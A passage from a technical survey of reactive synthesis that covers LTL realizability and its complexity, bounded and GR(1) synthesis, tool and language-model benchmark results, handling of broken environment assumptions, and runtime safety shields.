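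The environment can win by always sending the opposite of the last output, which breaks the formula by the second round. A winning strategy for the environment is called a counter-strategy. It is also a machine, here with one bit of memory. *Coverage Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2026) describes the environment in a two-player game as a system that aims to realize the negation of the specification. The roles differ slightly because the environment moves first in each round, so it must choose its input before it sees that round's output.

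The two formulas are easy to mix up. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) uses G (r ↔ X g) as its example of a realizable specification and explains that the environment sends the requests r. But the signal lists printed with the example assign r to the system and g to the environment, which makes the specification unrealizable.

### Why the cost is doubly exponential

A small formula can require an enormous amount of memory. Suppose the environment registers any number of codes of n bits each and then asks about one code, and the system must answer "yes" exactly if the environment has registered it. Let c₁ to cₙ be the wires that carry the codes. If exactly one question comes, after all the registrations, this formula expresses the requirement:

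F (ask ∧ yes) ↔ F (register ∧ (c₁ ↔ F (ask ∧ c₁)) ∧ … ∧ (cₙ ↔ F (ask ∧ cₙ))).

Its right-hand side is true if, at some registration, every bit matches the corresponding bit of the later question. The formula's length grows only linearly with n, but there are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of registered codes. The system must be in a different state for each set, because any two sets differ in some code that the environment may ask about. It therefore needs more than 4 billion states for n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

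The two exponentials arise at different points in the translation. A nondeterministic automaton for the formula can guess which registration will match the question and remember only that code, which takes about 2ⁿ states. This automaton can't be used as a game, because the right guess depends on future inputs and a strategy may use only past ones. The tool therefore has to make the automaton deterministic by tracking all possible guesses at once, which makes the number of states exponential in 2ⁿ.

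Some specifications thus have only enormous solutions, but Pnueli and Rosner's lower bound is stronger because it applies even to deciding whether a solution exists. The usual proof encodes the computations of a Turing machine that has 2ⁿ memory cells and whose moves are chosen by two players. The system makes one player's choices and writes out the successive contents of the memory, cell by cell, with an n-bit address on each. The environment makes the other player's choices and may object once, to the cell just written. A formula of polynomial length can require a disputed cell to follow correctly from the cells around the same address in the previous contents, because it only has to compare n address bits, much as in the code example. Because the environment can object only after a cell is written, the system must write every cell correctly, and it can win exactly when the machine accepts.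 Machines of this kind can solve every problem solvable in doubly exponential time.

Faster algorithms for parity games do not change this bound. A formula of length n leads to an automaton with up to N = 2^(2^O(n)) states but only k = 2^O(n) priorities. Even Zielonka's algorithm, at roughly N^k steps, takes

(2^(2^O(n)))^(2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n))

steps, which is already doubly exponential. The polynomial-time algorithms of November 2026 reduce the constant hidden in the upper exponent, but a polynomial in N is still doubly exponential in n. No other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case either. By the time hierarchy theorem, which says that more time lets computers solve strictly more problems, no singly exponential algorithm can solve a problem that is complete for doubly exponential time.

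In practice, tools gain most by producing smaller automata and by building only part of them. In *SemML*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) credit the return of the automaton method to translations that follow the structure of the formula and produce automata orders of magnitude smaller. These translations label each state with what remains to be satisfied. After an unanswered request by client 1, for example, the arbiter's label would be φ ∧ F g₁.

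SemML uses these labels to decide which part of the game to build first. A machine-learning model ranks the possible moves, the tool adds the most promising ones, and a solver checks whether one player already wins. The solver counts every unexplored position as a loss for the player whose strategy it is looking for, so if that player still wins, they also win the full game. A bad prediction can therefore slow the tool down but can't make its answer wrong.

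### Bounded synthesis

Many specifications have small solutions even though their automata are large. Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, looks for a small solution directly. It fixes a number of states, uses a constraint solver to search for a correct machine of that size, and increases the number if none exists.

The method avoids determinization by using an automaton for violations of the specification. For the arbiter, this automaton may at any moment guess that client 1's current request will never be granted. It then moves to a state u₁ and stays there until client 1 gets a grant, which ends that run of the automaton. A state u₂ does the same for client 2. A machine satisfies the liveness part of φ if no run of the automaton stays in u₁ or u₂ forever. The solver proves this by assigning a number to every reachable pair of a machine state and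 an automaton state. The numbers must never decrease along a step, and they must increase on every step into u₁ or u₂. A run that stayed in u₁ forever would return to the same pair, whose number would have to be greater than itself.

With one state, the solver finds no arbiter. A one-state machine gives the same answer every time both clients make requests, so at least one of u₁ and u₂ has a step back to the same pair. With two states, the solver can find the machine that alternates between A, which grants client 1, and B, which grants client 2. A request by client 1 in B moves the automaton to u₁ and the machine to A, and the grant in A ends the run. Assigning 1 to the pairs (A, u₁) and (B, u₂) and 0 to all others meets every condition.

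Bounded synthesis finds a machine with the fewest states, but it takes a long time when even the smallest machine is large, as in the code example. A failed search also doesn't show that a specification is unrealizable, unless the search has reached the doubly exponential bound on solution size. Tools therefore search for a counter-strategy of bounded size at the same time. Křetínský and colleagues recount in the 2025 paper that bounded synthesis was among the winning approaches in the annual competition before the new automaton translations overtook it.

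### GR(1) specifications and the AMBA bus

Another way to avoid the doubly exponential cost is to restrict the specifications. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its assumptions and guarantees can restrict the initial state, restrict each step by relating the current values of the signals to the next ones, and name conditions that must hold infinitely often. The liveness part has the form

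(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ),

where every aᵢ and bⱼ is a condition on a single state. If the environment makes each aᵢ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for each bⱼ.

The arbiter's specification fits this form after a small change. The requirement that every request is eventually granted is not a condition on a single state, so we add a bit for each client that records whether it is waiting, and require that "client 1 is not waiting" and "client 2 is not waiting" each hold infinitely often. Each state of the game is a combination of values for the signals and these bits, and we don't need to translate the specification to a parity automaton. With four signals and two waiting bits, the game has 2⁶ = 64 states.

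For a set S of states, let C(S) contain the states from which the system can make sure that the next state is in S, whatever the next input is. The winning region is then the fixed point

νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (bⱼ ∩ C(Z)) ∪ C(Y) ∪ (¬aᵢ ∩ C(X)).

A μ stands for a set that starts empty and grows until it is stable, and a ν for one that starts with all states and shrinks. The computation has three nested loops:

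- Z is the current candidate for the winning region. The outer loop removes states from which the system can't pursue some goal bⱼ without leaving Z.
- Y collects the states from which the system can get closer to bⱼ, as in an attractor computation.
- X adds the states in which the system can wait without getting closer, provided that some assumption aᵢ stays false while it waits. If it waits forever, the environment has broken its assumption.

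The resulting strategy pursues b₁, then b₂ and so on through bₙ, then starts again, so beyond the current state it only needs to remember which goal is next. For the arbiter, each goal takes one grant to reach, and the strategy can again alternate between the two clients.

With N states, the original algorithm took on the order of N³ steps, each an operation on a whole set of states. A later version by Roderick Bloem and colleagues reuses intermediate results and takes on the order of m·n·N² such steps. N is exponential in the number of signals, so the number of steps is singly exponential in the size of the specification.

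Bloem and colleagues tested the method in 2007 on the AMBA AHB bus, the chip designer ARM's standard for connecting the parts of a chip. They synthesized its arbiter and a buffer, and presented them as the first industrial examples built automatically from their specifications. The standard allows up to 16 masters, the components that can start a transfer. Each master has one wire to request the bus, one to request exclusive use and one to receive the grant. With 16 masters, these 48 wires alone have 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, combinations of values. The tool therefore uses binary decision diagrams, compressed graphs that can represent a large set of states without listing them.

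The AMBA specification also had to assume that a master that locks the bus eventually withdraws its request, because the others could never be served if it kept the bus locked forever. Another assumption is that bus devices are ready infinitely often.

How the designers wrote the specification greatly affected the result. Yashdeep Godhal, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger later rewrote it more compactly, which reduced both the synthesis time and the number of gates by about an order of magnitude. Synthesis remained difficult for large numbers of masters. In 2014 Bloem, Swen Jacobs and Ayrat Khalimov avoided this limit by synthesizing a 14-state component that serves one master. Any number of copies can be connected in a ring, so the size of the synthesis problem no longer depends on the number of masters.

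### How the tools compare

SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, runs them on specifications in a common format, with limits on time and memory. Strix won its LTL tracks from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. Schmitt and colleagues report that in 2025 ltlsynt solved 1297 of the 1586 specifications and SemML 1295. According to Křetínský and colleagues, SemML lost its lead because new specifications triggered a crash that was easy to fix. SYNT (2026), a workshop on synthesis, listed the 2026 competition results on its programme.

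For *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský and colleagues reran the main tools on 1585 specifications from the 2025 competition, with 30 minutes for each. Two tools in the table, Slugs (Rüdiger Ehlers and Vasumathi Raman) and Spectra (Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert), are for GR(1) and were not part of this comparison.

| Tool | Input | Method | Decided whether realizable | Solved when a circuit was required |
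|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | LTL | parity game, built in part with guidance from machine learning | 1412 | 1375 |
| Strix | LTL | parity game, built in part with hand-written rules | 1346 | 1330 |
| ltlsynt | LTL | parity game, built from the complete automaton | 1319 | 1213 |
| Slugs | GR(1) | nested fixed point on decision diagrams | – | – |
| Spectra | GR(1), with ready-made patterns and richer data types | nested fixed point on decision diagrams | – | – |

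The differences between the tools are larger than they look, because only 533 of the specifications could distinguish them. Every tool solved 924 specifications in under 10 seconds, and no tool solved another 128. Strix still had a slightly better average score for circuit size. When SemML skipped its most computationally intensive reductions, it produced circuits for 1392 specifications instead of 1375, but the circuits were clearly larger.

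These counts are little help in choosing between an LTL tool and a GR(1) tool for a new design. An LTL tool accepts any LTL formula, but there is no useful bound on its running time. A GR(1) tool has a much better bound, but the designer has to add bits such as "client 1 is waiting", either by hand or with the tool's patterns.

### Language models as synthesis tools

Two studies in 2026 gave language models the competition's specifications, checked every answer with a model checker, and reached opposite conclusions. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used 433 specifications known to be realizable. OpenAI's GPT-5, with one attempt and a medium reasoning setting, solved 229. The symbolic tool ltlsynt produced 396 solutions, each within ten minutes. The model checker confirmed 354 of these and ran out of time on the other 42. On average, ltlsynt took under 5 seconds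 per success, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5.

Schmitt and colleagues used all 1586 specifications, newer models and the highest reasoning settings. They asked the models for Verilog code. If a specification was unrealizable, the model had to supply a circuit that plays the environment's counter-strategy. GPT-5.5 solved 1392 specifications at the first attempt. When a circuit failed, the model checker returned a run that violated the specification, and the model tried again. After two such corrections, the total was 1467, or 92%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more with the corrections, from 1193 to 1355.

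The amount of reasoning seems to explain much of the disagreement between the two tests. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications without reasoning, and it solved steadily more as its reasoning got longer. The output format also mattered. In the earlier test, GPT-5 solved 229 specifications when it wrote in the model checker's language, but only 150 when it had to write out individual gates.

Schmitt and colleagues compared their results with the 2025 competition, in which the best tool solved 82%. SemML 2.0 has since narrowed the gap, deciding 89% and producing circuits for 87%. The competition's specifications are public, so the models' training data may have included some of them, although the researchers removed names and comments. Even so, the model checker proved each counted circuit correct, so its correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it. A model's failed attempt doesn't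 show whether a solution exists, whereas an automaton-based tool always reaches an answer given enough time and memory.

The models were worse at explaining such machines. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) synthesized Mealy machines from the same collection and gave models their transition tables. DeepSeek R1 predicted 96% of steps correctly, but correctly identified which inputs had been necessary for a given output in only 32%.

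### When the specification is wrong

Synthesis guarantees that the system satisfies the formula, but the formula may not be what the designer wanted. Automatic translation from plain language makes this risk measurable. Schmitt and colleagues wrote plain-language descriptions of 57 difficult specifications and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them into formal ones. On average, about 9 translations were provably equivalent to the intended specification, about 9 were provably different, about 13 had syntax errors that the model could not repair, and for 26 the comparison timed out. The model then built circuits, of which about 34 satisfied the translated specification and about 26 also passed the check against the intended one. For the other 8 or so, a designer would have had a valid proof that the circuit met the translated specification, but that specification might have been wrong.

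Before anyone builds a system, a realizability check can reveal mistakes that make its specification too strong. Suppose the designer of the arbiter wants to prevent unrequested grants and adds two rules, G (g₁ → r₁) and G (g₂ → r₂), so that a client can get a grant only while it is making a request. The specification is now unrealizable, even though each rule looks harmless.

Tools can help locate the conflict by computing an unrealizable core, a set of guarantees that no system can satisfy together but that becomes realizable if any one is removed. A simple method is to remove guarantees one at a time and check realizability again, putting a guarantee back only if the rest are realizable without it. In the example, one core consists of mutual exclusion, the two response guarantees and the new rule for client 2. By symmetry, a second core contains the new rule for client 1 instead.

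The counter-strategy shows why these four guarantees conflict. The environment makes both requests in every round until the arbiter grants the bus to client 1, then stops all requests. Client 2 also requested the bus in that round but didn't get it, and the new rule forbids granting it the bus later. If the arbiter never grants the bus to client 1, that client waits forever. In 2009 Robert Könighofer and colleagues turned such counter-strategies into a debugging method, in which the user plays the system's part against the environment and learns from losing where the specification is wrong.

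The designer can repair the specification in at least two ways. One is to assume that a client maintains its request until it gets a grant. The three-state machine from the table then satisfies the whole specification, but the arbiter's correctness depends on its clients' behaviour. The other is to weaken the new rules so that a grant requires only an unanswered request, whether earlier or current. The same machine satisfies these rules without any assumption.

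A realizability check does not detect when a specification is too weak. The original φ is realizable, but the smallest arbiter that satisfies it ignores its inputs and grants the bus to clients that never requested it. A designer discovers this only by examining the synthesized machine or checking it against further properties, such as "a client that makes no request gets no grant".

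## What happens when the environment breaks its assumptions

Many specifications, including that of the AMBA arbiter, are realizable only under assumptions about the environment. Designers usually write such a specification as an implication α → β, where α states the assumptions and β the guarantees. This is equivalent to ¬α ∨ β, so a program satisfies it whenever the assumptions fail, even if it meets none of the guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways a synthesized program can exploit this.

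A system may itself cause the environment's assumptions to fail. Suppose a specification says that if the environment makes requests infinitely often and never repeats a request before getting a grant, then the system must answer every request with a grant in the next round. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must break an assumption by either repeating the request too early or making no more requests. Bloem and colleagues compare this system to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

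The program may also stop doing anything useful once an assumption has failed. Suppose an arbiter must grant every request immediately but never grant two together, assuming that its two clients never make requests in the same round. If they ever do, the implication is true whatever happens next, so the arbiter may ignore all later requests. A tool that looks for the smallest circuit may well choose such an arbiter.

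### Leaving the environment able to meet its assumptions

The GR(1) method already prevents some of the first kind of behaviour. It requires the system to meet its safety guarantees as long as the environment has met its safety assumptions. So the system that never grants anything loses, because it misses the grant due one round after the first request. But if the guarantee requires only an eventual grant, that system wins again, since no finite delay violates a liveness guarantee.

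One way to close this gap is to swap the roles and check whether the environment can satisfy α whatever the system does. If it can, no system can force the assumptions to fail. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The request example doesn't meet it because the environment there depends on getting grants, even though that environment would work well with any reasonable arbiter.

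*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) restricts the system's strategy instead. The strategy must win, and after every finite history that can arise under it, the environment must still have a continuation that fulfils all the liveness assumptions. Such strategies are now often called graceful. A strategy that grants in the next round is graceful, but one that never grants is not, because no continuation after the first request satisfies the assumptions. The algorithm adds a fourth nested loop to the three in the GR(1) computation without changing the asymptotic running time.

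### A buffer that tolerates k violations

A graceful strategy lets the environment meet its assumptions, but the environment may still break them. The buffer game shows how much a program can then tolerate. With d = 1, where the program removes at most one message per round, the environment could overflow a buffer of capacity 2 from every position. Now assume that an empty round follows every burst of two messages. A burst into an empty buffer brings its content to 2. The program removes one message in that round and the other in the empty round. A message that arrives alone leaves in the same round, so the content never exceeds the capacity of 2.

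A violation is a round that follows a burst and still brings a message. Let v be the number of violations so far. After the program's move, the buffer contains at most v messages, or at most v + 1 if the environment has just sent a burst. To see this, consider how each kind of round changes the content that remains after the program's move:

- A burst increases it by one.
- A single message leaves it unchanged.
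- An empty round reduces it by one, unless it is already zero.

The content can therefore rise above its old bound only in a round that violates the assumption, which also increases v by one. Before the program removes a message, the content is at most v + 2, so a buffer of capacity k + 2 tolerates any k violations. But k + 1 violations can overflow it, because k + 2 bursts in a row bring the content to k + 3.

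This k is a limit for the whole run. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu (2014) synthesize systems with a renewable limit, a property called k-resilience. The guarantees must hold if at most k violations occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. The buffer doesn't have this property, however long the periods are. An environment that sends one message in every round breaks no assumption, but the program can then never remove the messages left over from earlier violations. The designer would have to assume some additional empty rounds, in each of which the program could remove one leftover message.

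### Guarantees that degrade gradually

No finite buffer can absorb unlimited violations. A weaker goal is to keep the damage proportional to the number of violations. Suppose the buffer has capacity 2 and discards any message that doesn't fit. Each violation leaves at most one surplus message and each loss removes one, so the buffer never loses more messages than there have been violations.

Starting in 2009, Bloem and colleagues turned this idea into a synthesis objective. The designer assigns weights to errors by the environment and by the system, and the tool searches for a system whose total error weight stays within a fixed multiple of the environment's. The buffer achieves a ratio of 1 if every violation and every lost message has weight 1. So does an arbiter that ignores one of two simultaneous requests and then continues normally.

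Liveness violations can't be counted step by step, so for liveness specifications Bloem and colleagues compared the number of assumptions that fail over the whole run with the number of guarantees that fail.

### Robust LTL

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted a measure of violation that needs no costs from the designer. Their logic, rLTL, has the same formulas as LTL but five truth values instead of two. For the formula "always p", the value depends on how often p holds:

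| Truth value | When "always p" has this value |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds in every round |
| 0111 | p fails in some rounds, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The four bits record whether the run satisfies the ordinary formulas G p, F G p, G F p and F p. An implication has the value 1111 if its right-hand side has at least as high a value as its left-hand side. Otherwise, as *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) explains, it has the value of the right-hand side. A small violation of the assumption therefore excuses only a small violation of the guarantee.

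For the buffer that discards messages, let p mean "this round is not a violation" and q mean "the buffer loses no message in this round". The implication from "always p" to "always q" has the value 1111 on every run. Finitely many violations cause finitely many losses. The buffer can lose a message in every round from some point on only if the environment sends a burst in each of those rounds, and then p also fails in every round after the first of these bursts.

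Another program stops removing messages after the first violation. If the environment sends a burst and then one message per round forever, the only violation is in the second round, so the assumption has the value 0111. The buffer loses every message from the third round on, so the guarantee and the implication both have the value 0001. In ordinary LTL, the implication is true on this run.

The additional truth values make automata larger. For a formula with m subformulas, the bound on the number of states grows roughly as 5^m instead of 2^m, and synthesis remains doubly exponential. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) reduces the base from 5 to 3 for a large fragment of the logic. The truth values are also coarse. A program that loses a thousand messages after a single violation still gets the value 1111, because a thousand is finite. Tabuada and Neider note that rLTL doesn't distinguish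 the violation of one assumption from the violation of several.

### How much an existing program tolerates

For a finished program there is no strategy left to choose, but we can ask which deviations of the environment it survives. Changjian Zhang, David Garlan and Eunsuk Kang proposed in 2020 to define a program's robustness as a set of behaviours instead of a number. It is the largest set of environment behaviours, beyond the expected ones, under which the program still has a given property. For a safety property, a tool can compute the set in four steps:

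1. Combine the program with an automaton that enters an error state when the property fails.
2. Hide the program's internal actions, and merge histories that the environment can't tell apart.
3. Work backwards from the error state and delete every environment action that could lead to it. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the safe environment behaviours.
4. Subtract the expected behaviours. Infinitely many usually remain, so group them by the point where they first deviate and show an example from each group.

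When a program removes one message per round from the buffer of capacity 2, the only dangerous action is to send a burst while a message is left over. The weakest assumption is therefore that at least one empty round occurs between any two bursts. The designer assumed that the empty round comes immediately after each burst, which is more than the program needs. An environment that repeatedly sends 2, 1 and 0 messages in successive rounds violates the designer's assumption infinitely often but never causes an overflow. The bound of k violations for capacity 2 + k is a worst case over all possible violations, whereas the set of dangerous actions also shows which violations are harmless.

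*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes deviations as transitions added to a model of the environment. In one state of the model for the buffer, the environment must send nothing in the next round. Adding a transition that lets the environment send one message and stay in that state is safe, but adding one that leaves it free to send another burst after that message is not.

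Zhang and colleagues applied their method to network protocols and to the interface of a radiation therapy machine, where the deviations are operator errors. The alternating-bit protocol, which numbers its messages and resends any that aren't acknowledged, tolerates a channel that loses or duplicates messages, but a simpler protocol designed for a perfect channel doesn't. Both protocols are correct on a perfect channel, so ordinary verification that assumes one doesn't reveal this difference. The 2023 study computed safe deviations for another radiation therapy interface, a voting machine, a fare collection protocol and a medical pump.

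### Environments that are not hostile

Bloem and colleagues criticise robust synthesis for optimizing only the worst case. Once a program does as well as it can against a perfect opponent, the objective doesn't require it to do better against a helpful one. Two early approaches address this. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) requires a system that can't enforce its guarantees to keep them achievable under some behaviour of the environment, whenever possible. The strategies in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) detect bad moves by the opponent and then enforce the highest rLTL value now possible.

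*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) goes further by replacing the hostile environment with one that has its own unknown goals. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. A hostile environment opens each door while the robot is far away and closes it when the robot approaches, so the robot can't win. The paper excludes this behaviour with two conditions: the robot's strategy, if it is graceful, must not affect which assumptions the environment fulfils, and each fulfilled assumption must hold again within some fixed but unknown number of steps.

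Before deployment, their method computes a graceful strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy meets as many guarantees as possible if the environment fulfils only that subset. At run time, the program estimates which subset is the right one. It keeps a score w for each assumption "infinitely often a", and a rate α at which the score declines:

- When a occurs, w returns to 1 and α shrinks by a constant factor λ.
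- When a does not occur, w becomes (1 − α)w.

If a stops occurring, w approaches 0. If a always recurs within n steps, w stays above (1 − λʲα₀)ⁿ after the j-th occurrence, where α₀ is the initial rate. This bound approaches 1 as j grows. The program turns the scores into probabilities for the subsets and draws a strategy at each step. Krishna and colleagues prove that, under the two conditions, the probability of using the right strategy approaches 1.

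Their tool, Grace, takes time exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, whereas the best bound they derive for combining the earlier robust and graceful methods is doubly exponential. Grace was faster than this combination on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On the hardest one, a scheduler with three assumptions and three guarantees, Grace took 46 minutes, while the combination timed out after an hour. On average, it took 72 to 274 steps for the probability of the right strategy to rise above 99% and stay there. However, the games were very small, with at most 54 positions.

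The proof no longer applies if the environment turns out to be hostile, as another of their examples shows. In each round the program shows one side of a coin, and the opponent sees it before showing a side or passing. The program must match the opponent on heads infinitely often and on tails infinitely often, assuming the opponent shows both sides infinitely often. The program wins with a simple static strategy of showing heads until the opponent shows heads, then tails until the opponent shows tails, and so on.

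The adaptive program loses to an opponent that always shows the opposite side. While the program shows heads, the opponent shows only tails. The program's observations then indicate that the opponent never shows heads, so it switches to tails. The opponent then shows heads, and the program eventually switches back. They never match, even though the opponent satisfies both assumptions.

### Opponents with a known set of strategies

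Sometimes the designer knows much more about the environment. In *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent*, Asta and Avni (2026) consider an opponent that follows one of m known strategies, but the program isn't told which. For example, a new warehouse robot may know that the existing robot always takes the shortest path to its package, but not which package that is. The new robot can sometimes find out by watching, though it may have to detour to a place where the candidate strategies differ.

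The program has to remember which candidates are still possible. Asta and Avni proved that deciding whether the program can win is NP-complete, even though the 2^m sets of candidates suggest an exponential-time algorithm. Once the program's strategy is fixed, each informative move by the opponent splits the current set of candidates into disjoint parts. These sets form a tree with at most m leaves in which every split has at least two branches, so at most 2m − 1 sets can occur. A winning strategy is therefore short enough to serve as a certificate, even for parity objectives. For partial-information games in general, even safety objectives need exponential time.

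The proof that the problem is NP-hard encodes the satisfiability problem for logical formulas. The program chooses truth values for the variables one at a time, and each candidate strategy stands for one clause. A candidate lets the program win as soon as the chosen values satisfy that candidate's clause. Until then, all remaining candidates behave the same way, so the program learns nothing that would help it choose. The program can therefore beat every candidate exactly when a single assignment satisfies all the clauses.

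If the designer also knows how likely each candidate is, an integer linear program of polynomial size finds the strategy most likely to reach the target. In one example, three candidates have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A test can identify the second, but nothing distinguishes the first from the third. The best strategy runs the test and assumes the first candidate if the test rules out the second, so it reaches the target with probability 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

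The complexity depends on details of the model. If each candidate may choose among several moves, for example among equally short paths, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If the program is also limited to a list of fixed strategies, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Repairing the specification

A violation at run time can also show that the specification needs to change. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from a realizable specification and a recorded run that breaks an assumption. They look for weaker assumptions that permit the run, and weaken the guarantees only as far as needed to keep the specification realizable.

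The simplest method deletes the violated assumptions and then deletes guarantees until the specification is realizable again. A mine-pump example shows why this is crude. The pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, on the assumption that the two never occur together. When they do, the method deletes one of the two guarantees. The resulting controller either keeps the pump on all the time, even in methane, or never turns it on. A better specification would require the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane.

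Georgescu and colleagues search for such changes automatically. Their algorithm can add a condition to the left-hand side of an implication, add an alternative to its right-hand side, or require something eventually instead of immediately. If the weakened assumptions make the specification unrealizable, the algorithm uses runs of the environment's counter-strategy to find which guarantees to weaken next.

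Their other main example is a bus arbiter that must not grant access while the bus is locked. The original assumption is that the bus is never locked, but the recorded run contains a lock. An earlier method, published by Titus Buckworth and colleagues in 2023, discarded both the assumption and the guarantee about locks. Assuming instead that the bus is unlocked infinitely often is enough to keep every guarantee.

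Georgescu and colleagues mention another repair, which is to assume that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter gives a grant. This brings back the first fault of the implication. If the environment locks the bus forever while a client is waiting, the arbiter can satisfy the implication only by making the assumption false with a forbidden grant.

In all five case studies, the learned specification was better, by the researchers' own criteria, than those obtained by deletion. The researchers also report that it preserved all the original guarantees. For the mine pump, no pump setting satisfies both guarantees when water and methane are both high, so preserving the guarantees can't mean that the controller handles the recorded situation.

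The search also takes a lot of computation. For the mine pump, it examined 4,571 candidate specifications, of which 3,762 were realizable, before selecting one. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow to use at run time and suggest preparing repairs for likely violations in advance.

### When to give up the worst case

The objection that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic is convincing for the cleaning robot. Real doors don't behave like the opponent in its game, and a designer who assumes they do gets no controller. But every less pessimistic model adds an assumption, which can fail just as the original ones can. When it does, the program may lose even though the environment meets every assumption in the original specification, as the coin game shows.

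How serious this is depends on the kind of guarantee. No finite beginning of a run affects whether a GR(1) liveness guarantee holds, and the adaptive strategies of Krishna and colleagues never leave the region from which a graceful strategy wins the original game. A program can therefore try an adaptive strategy and return to a static winning strategy at any time, which restores its worst-case guarantee.

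Safety violations can't be undone in this way. Asta and Avni give an example of a car about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which is assumed to go either straight or right. If the oncoming car does something else, the controller may detect the broken assumption too late to avoid a collision. It is therefore reasonable to use less adversarial models of the environment for liveness and efficiency, but to keep assuming the worst case for safety, for instance with a separate shield that corrects unsafe outputs.

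## Enforcing a safety specification while the system runs

Synthesis turns one winning strategy into a complete system. A shield uses the same game but leaves the decisions to another program, which may be too complex to verify or may still be learning, and intervenes only when that program is about to make a losing move.

### From a winning region to a shield

In a safety game, the program wins every play that stays in its winning region, and the program always has a move that keeps the play there. A shield can therefore permit every move that stays in the winning region and forbid all others. This rule is the most permissive winning strategy because any move it forbids leads to a position from which the environment can force a violation.

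For the buffer with capacity 2 and d = 2, the attractor computation left E₀, P₀, P₁ and P₂ as the winning region. Suppose the buffer contains two messages and the controller proposes to remove only one. That move would not itself cause an overflow, but it leads to E₁, which is outside the region, so the shield removes two messages instead.

In this buffer every position has exactly one permitted move, so the shield leaves the controller no freedom. With a capacity of 3, the controller has some freedom. The buffer is then safe as long as at most one message remains after each of the controller's turns, because the environment can add only two more.

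| Messages in the buffer | Removals that the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 |

A pre-shield gives the controller the list of permitted moves before it chooses. A post-shield lets the controller choose and replaces the choice if it is not on the list. With two messages in the buffer, for example, a post-shield accepts a proposal to remove one and corrects a proposal to remove none. A pre-shield requires a controller that can choose from a changing list. A post-shield works with any controller, even one that cannot be modified, but it also needs a rule for choosing which permitted move to substitute.

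### Interfering rarely and briefly

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too large to verify. The shield enforces only a few critical properties and works for any design, so the difficulty of computing it doesn't depend on the design's complexity. One example is a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other.

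A shield could satisfy all three properties by showing red to everyone forever. Bloem and colleagues rule this out by requiring the shield to change an output only when the design has left the winning region, and to resume copying the design's outputs within k steps. They call such a shield k-stabilising.

How long the shield interferes depends on which correction it makes. Suppose a faulty design switches green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield could leave the farm road green for another step, but the highway's green light would still be illegal in the next step, and the shield would have to intervene again. If it shows red to both roads instead, the highway can legally turn green one step later, and the shield can go back to copying the design. Bloem and colleagues' tool found this 1-stabilising shield, which needs 5 latches and 41 gates, in a fraction of a second.

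After an error, the shield also needs a state from which to check the design's later outputs. If the design gives green to both roads, the intended output could have been any of several legal combinations. The shield tracks all the corresponding states and rules out those that don't fit later outputs. This avoids counting a second error that the design did not make, but the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the size of the specification. For the AMBA bus arbiter, synthesis took 0.1 seconds for one set of three properties and 242 seconds for a set of four. Three other sets exceeded the one-hour limit.

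For some specifications, no k is large enough. Suppose a system must choose one of two modes in its first step and keep it forever. If the first output fits neither mode, the shield has to pick one. The design may then continue in the other mode, and the shield would have to override the design forever because of a single error.

Counting steps is only one way to measure interference. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, a 2019 paper, lets the designer set a hard limit on deviations and then minimises the number of output signals the shield changes over time.

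### Why liveness needs a different method

An arbiter may be required to eventually grant every request. After a request, it can wait one more round and still win, so waiting never leaves the winning region. But an arbiter that waits in every round violates the requirement. For every n, there is a winning strategy that waits n rounds before granting the request, and a rule that permits all these strategies also permits waiting forever. So there is no most permissive winning strategy, and no particular round in which a shield would have to intervene.

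The usual solution is to set a deadline. "Every request gets a grant within 10 rounds" is a safety property, and an ordinary shield can enforce it. Long deadlines can make the shield slow to synthesize and large, because it has to count rounds. For one common pattern, in which p must occur before r once q has occurred, Bloem and colleagues raised the deadline from 12 to 16 steps. Synthesis time rose from 5 to 377 seconds, and the circuit grew from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

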